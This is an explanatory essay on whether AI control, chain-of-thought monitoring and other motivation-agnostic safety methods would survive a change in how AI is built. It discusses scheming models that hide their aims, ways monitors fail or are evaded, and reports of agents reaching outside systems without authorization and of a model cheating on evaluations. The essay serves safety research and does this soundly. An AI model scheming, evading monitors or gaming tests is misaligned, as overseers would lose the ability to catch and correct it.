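# Motivation-agnostic AI safety research as a hedge against a change of AI paradigm

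## What motivation-agnostic safety claims, and what a change of AI paradigm would alter

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with misalignment, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines as cases where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that equals highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Developers can try to prevent misalignment by giving a system good motives. They can also try to make serious harm impossible, or at least hard to commit unnoticed, whatever the system's motives. A method of the second kind is motivation-agnostic, meaning that the argument for it does not depend on what the system wants or on how training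 gave it those wants.

Researchers claim this property for several programmes. In AI control, they design checks and restrictions for a model that may be hostile. In formal verification, they look for mathematical proofs about what a system can do. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed systems in general, however they are built. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that the supervisor could not judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which models point out each other's errors to a judge.

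The most capable AI systems today are language models, and most safety research is about them. If their successors work differently, results tied to language models could lose much of their value. Research that ignores a system's motivations may be a hedge against that loss, depending on what else it assumes.

### Changing what an AI wants, or what it can do

Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes motivation control from option control. On his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. That preference depends partly on the options, such as how likely an escape is to succeed and what happens to the AI if it behaves. It also depends on the AI's values, meaning how much it wants power, dislikes certain means, and minds failing. Motivation control works on the values, while option control holds them fixed and changes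 the options, for instance by tightening security at the laboratory so that a model cannot copy itself out.

Only the part of option control that removes dangerous options or makes them less likely to succeed is motivation-agnostic. Carlsmith also counts "rewarding cooperation" as option control. Developers offer an AI something in return for good behaviour, which only works if the AI wants it. He partly addresses this by suggesting rewards that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, but the size of the reward still has to depend on how much the AI wants.

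The same distinction applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts them by their main claim. In an inability argument, the claim is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, it is that the system could not do so given the measures around it. Neither claim depends on the system's motives. A trustworthiness argument does, because its claim is that the system will behave well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on the word of credible AI advisers.

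A developer whose safety argument doesn't depend on what an AI system wants still has to know roughly how capable the system is. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which builds safety cases for AI systems that might manipulate people, points out that inability and control arguments both require the system's capabilities to be below some threshold. A control argument relies on a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to find attacks at least as good as any the AI would find for itself. That becomes hard to defend once the system is about as good as human experts, and the safety case then has to rely on the system's trustworthiness, and so on its learned goals and training. Carlsmith arrives at much the same limit. His central worry is strategies that people could neither have thought of nor recognise while an AI is carrying them out.

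### Ignoring motives is not ignoring the machine

People often conflate two claims about motivation-agnostic work. The first is that the argument holds however the system got its goals, and the second is that it holds for any kind of system.

Suppose a developer has a language model write software, and a second program reads the model's written reasoning before any of the code runs. The program flags passages that plan sabotage, and a person reviews them. This method does not depend on whether the model plans sabotage out of ambition, through some accident of training, or because a stranger hid instructions in a document it read. But the program can only detect a plan that the model puts into words. If the developer switches to a model that plans in its internal numerical states, the program has no plan to read, and the method stops working even if the new model's motives are the same.

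A safety result can also survive a change of paradigm without being motivation-agnostic. A theorem about agents with preferences of a certain form may hold for any machine that has such preferences, whether it is a language model or something not yet invented, but it depends entirely on what the agent wants. Dependence on the paradigm is a matter of degree. A sandbox, which cuts a program off from the network and the rest of the computer, does not need readable text, but it does need the program to run on hardware that the developer controls.

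Here, "paradigm change" means a change in how developers build or train the most capable AI systems that is large enough to invalidate assumptions based on today's language models. A new design does not count if those assumptions still hold, however novel its engineering.

### The current recipe

Developers now train language models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of mostly human-made data. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that scores well. The reward may come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. Once the developer releases the model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed.

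The balance between these stages matters a good deal for safety. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 2*, the second of two 2025 essays, that nearly all of a language model's competence comes from pretraining. He illustrates this with figures he admits are half-invented. The chance of a model producing a particular hard mathematical proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On those numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. The later stages mostly select among patterns of behaviour that the model has already learned from people.

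Byrnes thinks this also explains why language models tend to seem decent. Pretraining turns an observation (a person wrote this next) into a behaviour (write this next), and people who are pleasant in text are usually not planning a betrayal. He adds that the pattern could fail if reinforcement learning grows large enough, since that stage selects for success by whatever means works. There is some sign of a shift in that direction, as improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the year's International AI Safety Report. The current training recipe is therefore already changing, and some of the effects of a paradigm change might arrive gradually while language models remain central.

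### Four possible changes

Opaque reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numerical states, with no text to read. Readable reasoning consists of intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, that a model writes in human language. Today's models are built on the transformer, a network design that passes input through a fixed stack of layers, so they can take only a limited number of sequential steps before they have to output a word. To reason for longer, they write text and take it back in as input. Shah and colleagues say that current designs gave up much of the power to reason in sequence so that pretraining could run in parallel, and they argue from this that very powerful reasoning at run time may need a new architecture. If so, that architecture could strengthen a system's opaque reasoning and also remove the text that monitors read.

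With continual learning, a system keeps changing after its developer has deployed it. Language models already learn within a conversation, but they lose what they learned when it ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens to amnesia. Experts disagree about how hard this is to fix. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, see a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The consequences for safety depend largely on where the learning is stored. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better note-taking and longer context may be useful enough without new theory. In that version, the weights stay frozen and the memory is a text file that an overseer can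 read. If the learning is stored in the weights instead, the system in use is no longer quite the one that passed the safety tests.

Byrnes expects the latter. He argues that even an AI with good intentions at one moment becomes a different AI as it runs, because it discovers new options and new ways of seeing its situation. Tests of its abilities can mislead for the same reason, since it may later work out something it failed to understand during the test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call goal drift, but leave it mostly to later work, partly because AI systems were poor at picking up new skills on the spot. As evidence, they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Leading models now score very highly on the original ARC-AGI, which weakens this reason for putting the problem off, although solving puzzles within one session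 is not lasting learning.

Developers might also come to rely on agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, with little training on human text. Such an agent would not have learned a range of human behaviours to select from. It would do what it had been rewarded for in training, using methods it found itself.

The remaining possibility is a sudden jump in capability, which could happen without a new kind of machine. A jump would directly weaken any motivation-agnostic method that depends on an upper limit to the system's capability. If developers tested a control scheme against last month's model, the results may be little guide to whether it would work on a far more capable one.

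### Brain-like AGI as a worked example

These changes could happen separately, but Byrnes thinks they will come together, or nearly so, which makes his scenario a hard test for any method claimed to work regardless of paradigm. He expects what he calls brain-like AGI, meaning systems that use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain to do what people do, such as inventing a science or building a company from nothing. He places it within actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict what its actions will lead to and to estimate how good each outcome would be, and picks plans accordingly. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without being given the rules, though Byrnes does not think the two are exactly alike.

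He expects it mainly because brains exist. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a very rapid climb to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything), he describes the human cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit inside a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet that one design produced farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that researchers are compensating with enormous amounts of computing and labour.

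He estimates that training a human-level system might take one consumer gaming graphics card. Getting from the point where the approach first looks relevant to AGI to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast built around language models. He thinks this would take at most two years and possibly no time at all, since a single training run could cross both thresholds. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far past it. He thinks a system that imitates people becomes useful quickly but is then limited by what people already know, while one that works everything out for itself avoids that limit but does nothing impressive until late.

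The cortex is good evidence that a learning algorithm very unlike a language model can do general intellectual work, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot. Byrnes says he believes they cannot, but explicitly declines to argue for it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but points to exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and suggests that some simple ideas just take a long time to find. A better objection, which he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that machines' advantages over brains, such as speed, scale and copying, could arrive before human-level ability and make up for other defects, so that progress would look gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that he cannot see what it would be, but this reply rests on what he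 can imagine. His research estimate is also a guess, as he acknowledges.

The scenario is still useful because it shows what happens to safety methods when the kind of AI changes but people still don't trust it. A language model picks up human desires and habits along with human behaviour. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would instead learn about people the way anyone learns about a waterfall. It would see a man queue and get ice cream, and learn that queues lead to ice cream, without coming to want to queue or to care about the man. Its desires would come from its reward function, a piece of code, and nobody knows what to write in it. If the system were rewarded for behaviour that looks good to observers, it could learn either "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught", and Byrnes expects it to learn the latter.

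If an AI's motives will probably be bad, it makes sense to use a safety method that does not need good ones. But Byrnes is about as pessimistic about one such method, having AIs supervise AIs, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. He does not know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy enough to be the supervisor. Even a trustworthy supervisor would have to learn the stronger system's new concepts to judge its work, and its own outlook might change along the way. Spot checks would not save much labour either. If an AI has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, a supervisor looking at one decision in isolation cannot tell whether it is sound without going through most of those six months of work itself.

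These objections concern whether a trusted, weaker related system exists, whether the overseen system stays fixed, and whether an outsider can judge its output. None of them depends on the system's motives as such. So far, language models have been relatively easy to oversee in all three respects.

### What Google DeepMind assumes instead

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, make it their first core assumption that frontier AI will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. In that paradigm, as they define it, developers scale up computation and data, turn these into ability through learning and search, and improve algorithms to use them more efficiently. In support, they note that the approach has worked so far and that its inputs can plausibly keep growing, citing a projection that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4. They add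 that rival approaches would start far behind in money and expertise, and they find none close to competitive. They do not claim that this is decisive. They say their plan would fail gracefully if progress stalled, because the danger would recede too, but that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" if a new paradigm takes over.

The assumption is broader than it sounds. In the interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the paper, what would violate it. Albanie said that giving up transformers would not, and that evolutionary search would probably still fit. He had to go as far as uploaded human brains, or expert systems in which learning plays no central part, to find something that would. Filan observed that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions, and Albanie agreed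 that this assumption was one of the looser ones.

The definition is loose enough that, on Albanie's reading, Byrnes's brain-like AGI could count as a continuation of the current paradigm, since it learns and plans, and Byrnes calls it a special case of machine learning. But it conflicts with the emphasis on scale, because it would need so little computing, and it conflicts even more with a separate assumption in the paper, approximate continuity. This assumption holds that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, though not necessarily over time. DeepMind's plan therefore allows for a period of very fast progress if AI systems doing research add a great deal of effort, but not for superintelligence after thirty person-years of work on something that had looked like a toy.

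So AI could remain "learning plus search" and still not produce text for a monitor to read. Shah and colleagues partly allow for this. They choose methods that developers could apply to today's models at short notice, but they also recommend investing in slower bets, including agent foundations and formal methods.

### Five questions for each method

What a method takes for granted about the machine comes out under five questions.

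1. Can developers run, pause and inspect the system? Control methods need this, since they treat the model as an untrusted insider on the developer's own premises. If Byrnes is right about computing costs, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and many of them would have no premises worth the name. Continual learning complicates inspection as well, because the system that developers pause today may differ from the one they examined last week.

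2. Can anyone check its outputs? A short program with tests is one thing, and a strategy that rests on half a year of private learning is another. Speed counts here as well as difficulty, since a correct verdict that arrives after the damage is no use.

3. Is there a trusted overseer close enough in ability? Carlsmith's examples of trusted labour are people and very weak AI systems such as GPT-4. A trusted weaker model is a less capable model that its users judge unlikely to be working against them, and the current recipe has left a long line of candidates. A new paradigm might start with none, and a sudden jump could leave the old ones too far behind to help.

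4. Does training behave as the argument assumes? Methods that ignore motives may still lean on training. In a control evaluation, for instance, the red team can fine-tune or prompt the model to attempt harm and then measure how well it does. The result means little if those techniques fail to bring out the model's full ability.

5. Can anyone write the desired property down? Formal verification needs a specification, a precise statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. It also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. With a language model a developer can often get by with ordinary English, because the model has absorbed what people usually mean by it. Byrnes's agent would offer no such help. But a specification of effects on the world describes the world, and a good one would carry over from one kind of AI to another.

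A method can do well on some of these and badly on others. The text-reading monitor needs the first and depends heavily on the second and third, while a proof about effects depends mostly on the fifth.

### Producing a result and trusting it

All five questions are about whether a safety result would hold. Getting the result is a separate problem and may have quite different requirements. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research to keep pace. Much of that would be bootstrapping, where one generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. They acknowledge that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this possible. Their second line limits the harm a misaligned model can do, but it does not make the model try its best. A model that wanted to spoil the research could do so in ways that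 are hard to detect, because novel research is hard to verify.

Byrnes doubts that next-paradigm AI could contribute anything to alignment research in time. He argues that by the time it was good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task. He also notes that wrong alignment ideas have often impressed people, so an AI that cared only about impressing its overseers could do so with a bad idea. He welcomes help from language models but expects it to be modest.

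A safety result is a better hedge when trust in it depends less on the system that produced it. Suppose a language model finds a certificate, which is a proof that some system meets its specification within a given world model, and a simple program can check that proof. The proof remains valid even if the language model was untrustworthy or becomes obsolete a few years later, though people still have to judge whether the specification and the world model describe the right things. By contrast, if a red team shows in a control evaluation that a monitor catches sabotage by one language model, the finding is about that model and that monitor. When a new kind of system arrives, somebody has to run the evaluation again, assuming the new system still produces something the monitor can read.

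## AI control: safety that assumes the model may be hostile

Researchers in AI control assume that the model they want to use may be working against them. Redwood Research, which developed much of the agenda, compares the problem to corporate security in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model. A careful company can't be sure that none of its employees has taken a bribe, so it arranges its work to stay safe even if one has. Redwood wants AI laboratories to treat their own models the same way.

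The main threat it has in mind is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. The risk from scheming is a product of two probabilities:

risk = P(the model schemes) × P(catastrophe, given that it schemes)

Alignment research tries to make scheming less likely, while control research tries to make it less likely to succeed. A developer who can show that a schemer would almost certainly fail may assume the worst and set the probability of scheming to 1. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses tests of a model's abilities to estimate the probability that it would succeed if it schemed. The model's motives affect only whether it schemes, so the rest of the argument is motivation-agnostic.

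A control argument can easily come to depend on the model's motives by accident. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies control arguments as "capability-oriented", meaning they rest on what a system can do. But it gives the same label to training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses may still be able to comply, and a hostile one could stop refusing whenever it liked. A control argument can only count restrictions that would hold even if the model were hostile.

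Redwood Research applies this rule strictly in control evaluations, counting only methods that rely on the model being unable to do something. It excludes methods that depend on how a model represents ideas internally or how its training generalises, because a schemer might not work the way the developers expect. This is the best reason to think control might still work if the way models are built changes, since a new design is less likely to invalidate an argument that assumes little about a model's internals.

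Control also has a limited goal. Redwood counts it as a success if developers catch a model misbehaving before it does catastrophic harm, because they would then have evidence of serious misalignment and be far more likely to shut the model down. Redwood hopes to control systems that are useful enough to make later AI much safer, perhaps by speeding up research thirtyfold, but not yet able to defeat the safeguards. It does not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AI.

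### Security and judgement

AI control combines ordinary computer security with judging the AI's work before anyone relies on it. The security measures, such as limiting what a system can access, isolating it from networks and logging what it does, require only control of the hardware. Judging the work also requires understandable outputs and a checker the developer can trust.

Security is the part that should carry over to a new paradigm, although it is hard to do well even now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that AI agents at more than one laboratory reached outside systems without authorization in 2026.

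However, a developer can't rely on security alone. A perfectly isolated AI is safe but useless, because nobody receives its work. Once people run its code or follow its advice, it affects the world outside the sandbox, so someone has to judge whether the work is safe to use. Security measures can limit and record what gets out, but they can't show whether a research plan has been sabotaged.

Opaque reasoning would not affect access limits or isolation. The checker would lose the model's written reasoning but could still inspect the finished work. Opaque reasoning would also weaken the evaluation itself, though less obviously. Redwood Research expects human red teams to find better attacks than the model, partly because language models can do little step-by-step thinking without writing it down, while people can plan for months. A model that could think at length in its internal states would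 erode that advantage. Developers would also find it harder to train such a model to show its full ability, because they could not supervise its intermediate steps. Redwood calls opaque reasoning one of the main reasons the first really useful systems might be uncontrollable, although it thinks control could survive a substantial amount of it.

Continual learning would take away another advantage. A red team can learn from failed attacks and try again. A deployed model that fails may get caught, and even if it doesn't, today's limits on memory may stop it from learning much. A system that remembered all its work could gradually learn how its safeguards behave. Isolation would still help, but the developer would have to keep repeating the evaluation.

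*How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, addresses this objection. His critic suggested that developers might switch to systems that learn during use, spend a billion times more computation on a single attempt at a task, or adopt designs that plan with an internal model of the world. The critic thought any of these changes would make it very hard to guess whether the most advanced systems were controllable. Greenblatt agreed that this was a serious concern and that it was hard to be confident in advance. He still saw fairly basic reasons to expect control to be roughly possible, unless the new systems had an unlucky mix of abilities.

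That condition matters most for agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Redwood Research thinks that the first very useful AIs probably won't be wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. It reasons partly from language models, whose strengths and weaknesses are not wildly different from people's, but admits that this reasoning rests on few examples. An agent that learned little from human text might have a much stranger mix of abilities. It could be brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at the research its developer wanted. Security measures would then have to stop a much stronger attacker, and a human checker might not understand the agent's work at all.

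A sudden jump in capability would threaten the whole plan, which needs a period when AI is useful but still controllable. Redwood thinks this period could well be as short as six months or a year if developers move as fast as they can. It also illustrates why stronger AI might not help much. Suppose that making all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years of research without AI, and that setting up the safeguards takes three months. With AI that speeds research up thirtyfold, the job takes a year and three months. With AI that speeds it up 3,000-fold, the research takes under four days but the safeguards still take three months, so the stronger system saves about a year but is far more dangerous. A paradigm change could also add setup time. If the new kind of system needed another three months of preparation and stayed controllable for only six, half of the useful period would be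 gone before the work began.

### Everything rests on estimates of ability

Developers have to judge ability at every step of a control argument, not only when they compare the red team with the model. They trust a weaker model because they think it is too limited to scheme, and they have to know that the stronger model is not too much more capable than its checkers.

*Safety Cases* describes the usual way to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability. A red team lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that the system would have to be able to do to carry out any of them. Developers fine-tune the system on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it could not cause the catastrophes. The conclusion follows only if the proxies are well chosen and fine-tuning brings out what the system can do.

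Greenblatt's critic thought this last assumption was the weakest point in the case for control. Language models are much better than people at predicting the next piece of text, but nobody knows how to apply that skill to other tasks. A model might likewise be far better at pursuing its own aims than at anything its developers can get it to demonstrate. Greenblatt replied that control needs to account only for abilities the model can use for its own ends, but he accepted that the problem could be pretty bad for superhuman abilities.

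If a control evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 per cent, Redwood Research would guess that the true figure was more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation might be wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the evaluators missed something important, and that the risk is 50 per cent if they did and 1 per cent if they didn't. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.9 per cent. Better safeguards that cut the measured risk tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, would reduce the total only to about 5.1 per cent, because 5 percentage points come from the possibility that the evaluators missed something.

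Measuring what AI agents can do has been getting harder. METR, an organisation that tests them, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

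A ceiling of this kind is a particular problem for control. Solving a hard task shows that a model has at least that much ability, but a control argument depends on an upper limit on what the model could do. Testers cannot establish that limit when the model has solved nearly all the available tasks.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended mostly on how the testers scored cheating, meaning attempts to exploit flaws in the test or use forbidden methods. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when they counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when they excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when they counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other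 test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

That was a reasonable judgement about one more model in a familiar series, but a developer could not rely on the trend after a sudden jump or a change of design.

Time horizons don't directly measure whether a model could defeat a particular set of safeguards, so METR's difficulties don't prove that control evaluations fail. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software and research, which makes it harder still to infer one dangerous ability from another. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's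 Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But even with extensive access to non-public data, METR could say no more than that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redwood Research can fairly argue that a model's motives are harder to judge than its abilities. Its paper *AI Control* argues that as models get better at recognising tests and reasoning strategically, it will become harder to verify that they are trustworthy, and so more important to limit the damage if they are not. But a control argument is only as good as its estimates of the model's abilities, and those estimates are least reliable for a system unlike any before it.

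### Does control address the main danger?

John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), argues that control researchers are working on a small part of the problem. He imagines that developers will first have AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, and later superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence is much more dangerous, so the main job of the early AI is to help people solve alignment before developers build it.

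The early AI could fail at that job without scheming. It might produce what Wentworth calls "slop", research that looks fine but is wrong. Nobody could safely test the research on a real superintelligence, so the laboratory might believe it had solved alignment, build one, and find out too late that it hadn't. Wentworth expects slop even from AI that does excellent work in fields where developers can check its answers, because elsewhere training tends to reward whatever appeals to the graders.

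He also doubts that work on today's models will carry over to later ones. Even if models kept reasoning in text, that text might one day resemble the records of an entire society, with far too much for people to review and samples that are hard to judge from. In the comments, he says his median guess is that strong AI is about one more transformer-scale paradigm shift away. If he is right, control research on language models might come too early even for the first of his two stages.

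Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control at Redwood, accepted much of this as a fair account of the agenda's limits, but not as a reason to give control less than about 20 per cent of safety research. He thought that stopping early AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research was "quite robustly good". He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, though he conceded that most past work had been about preventing sudden catastrophes. Other defenders argued that controlled AIs would only have to help build successors that people could trust with the rest of the work of aligning superintelligence.

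Wentworth returned to the argument eight months later and said he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but not settled it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's objection is still strong against treating control as a complete plan, but Shlegeris says control isn't one. The objection is a weaker reason to stop control research, because bad alignment work is harder to spot if AIs do some of it badly on purpose.

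In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit raised a different worry, that control may generalise poorly to stronger systems and may make the overall outcome worse. Safeguards could prevent the moderate accidents that would frighten people into acting, then fail against a system powerful enough to cause an irreversible one. A commenter on Wentworth's post had the same concern. One reply was that the concern applies equally to alignment research, which also prevents accidents. Another was that control can catch a model misbehaving and so provide a warning without the accident.

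The second reply works only if people find a foiled attempt as alarming as real harm. The events of 2026 give Kulveit some support. After agents had reached outside systems, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By contrast, when OpenAI detected and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was reassured that the company would also notice something worse. METR may well have been right, but Redwood's argument depends on people reacting with alarm. The evidence is thin, since neither case involved a model caught attempting a catastrophe.

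### The two-phase arithmetic

Another commenter assigned probabilities to Wentworth's two stages. Humanity has to survive both, so its overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving the first multiplied by the chance of surviving the second. The commenter assumed a 10 per cent risk of disaster with early AI and a 99 per cent risk with superintelligence, and supposed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the early risk to 5 per cent, while a billion spent on alignment would cut the later risk to 98 per cent. Each investment roughly doubles the odds of surviving its stage, because the commenter assumed that the two fields are equally neglected and equally easy to advance.

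The first three rows of the table follow those assumptions. The last two change them, using invented figures, to reflect how Shlegeris and Kulveit think control might affect the second stage.

| Case | Survive early AI | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| More control | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| More alignment | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0180 |
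| Control also prevents sabotage of research | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.0143 |
| Control also suppresses useful warnings | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.0086 |

On the original numbers, control adds 0.0005 to the chance of survival and alignment adds 0.009, 18 times as much. Even perfect control of early AI would raise the total only to 0.01. The commenter nevertheless concluded that both were worth billions, because even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival is very valuable. The commenter therefore did not consider the model a case against control research. But someone with a limited budget would fund alignment first.

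The ranking depends almost entirely on the assumed risks. If early AI instead carried a 50 per cent risk and superintelligence only 10 per cent, the baseline chance of survival would be 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45. Doubling the odds of surviving early AI would raise it to about 0.60, while halving the later risk would raise it only to 0.475, so control would be much the better choice. In general, the same improvement in odds is worth more at the stage people are less likely to survive.

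The result also depends on the assumption that the stages are independent. If control prevents sabotage and so raises the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1 to 1.5 per cent, its benefit is about ten times larger than in the original calculation. A much smaller change would justify Kulveit's worry, because control does more harm than good if it lowers that chance from 1 per cent to below about 0.95 per cent. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely enough to rule out either possibility.

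A change of paradigm would reduce the expected value of both investments, because some of the results would no longer apply. If control and alignment results were equally likely to still apply, alignment would keep its 18-fold advantage. Access limits and isolation would probably carry over better than alignment methods that depend on how language models learn from human text, but on these numbers control would be the better investment only if its results were more than 18 times as likely to still apply.

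## Readable reasoning: how much oversight depends on it

In AI control, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can work without assumptions about the model's motives, but only if the model writes out its reasoning in human language. Today's models do so because of how transformers work and because developers pretrain them on human text. A new paradigm might use neither transformers nor pretraining on human text.

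### Why language models write out their steps

A transformer can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output a token, which is a word or part of a word. It works through its layers in order, and a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text. But results from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the text that the model writes.

Suppose a calculation takes 300 steps, each depending on the last, and one pass through a model's layers can perform 50. The model needs six passes and has to write down a partial result after each of the first five. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and government. It concludes that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks.

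A model could in principle use English words as a private code that people couldn't understand. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining teaches them to use words roughly as people do. The reasoning can also reveal more than the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. When models exploit a flaw in a test or obey a malicious instruction, they often write this in their chains of thought.

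An agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning might still write notes to itself, but if it learned from little human text, people might not be able to understand them. A system that can feed results back through its own circuits might not need notes.

### Three ways a monitor can fail

A monitor fails if there is no text, if the text leaves out the reasoning that mattered, or if nobody can understand it.

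Whether a model will write out its reasoning depends on why it does so. It may need to in order to do the task, or it may merely tend to. Korbak and colleagues put much more trust in the first case, since a tendency can disappear in the next round of training. They think many of the most serious harms, such as those that take planning and concealment, require hard reasoning, but not all do.

Written reasoning can also mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These rates are weaker evidence against monitoring than they look, because taking a hint requires very little thought and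 the models had no need to write about it. The experiment mostly measured their tendency to disclose. It doesn't show that a model could plan a long operation without writing anything down.

For the third kind of failure, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade other models' reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A model could score high on both and still show the second failure, by writing a clear and complete argument for an answer it had reached some other way.

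Korbak and colleagues list several ways developers could lose readable reasoning. Large amounts of reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning might make it less honest, and even rewarding good-looking answers could have some of this effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. New architectures might remove the need to reason in text. They recommend that developers publish measurements of monitorability and consider them when choosing a design or deciding whether to release a model. They don't recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because supervising a model's reasoning might turn out to make the model safer.

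Developers can apply some of this pressure by mistake. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read them. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern its author would otherwise have had about the incident.

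*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that for such safety cases to work, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs", or developers need another model that can translate the AIs' reasoning into text.

### Monitorability in 2026

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI paper, introduced tests in which one model does a task and another, the monitor, answers questions about what the first model did. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

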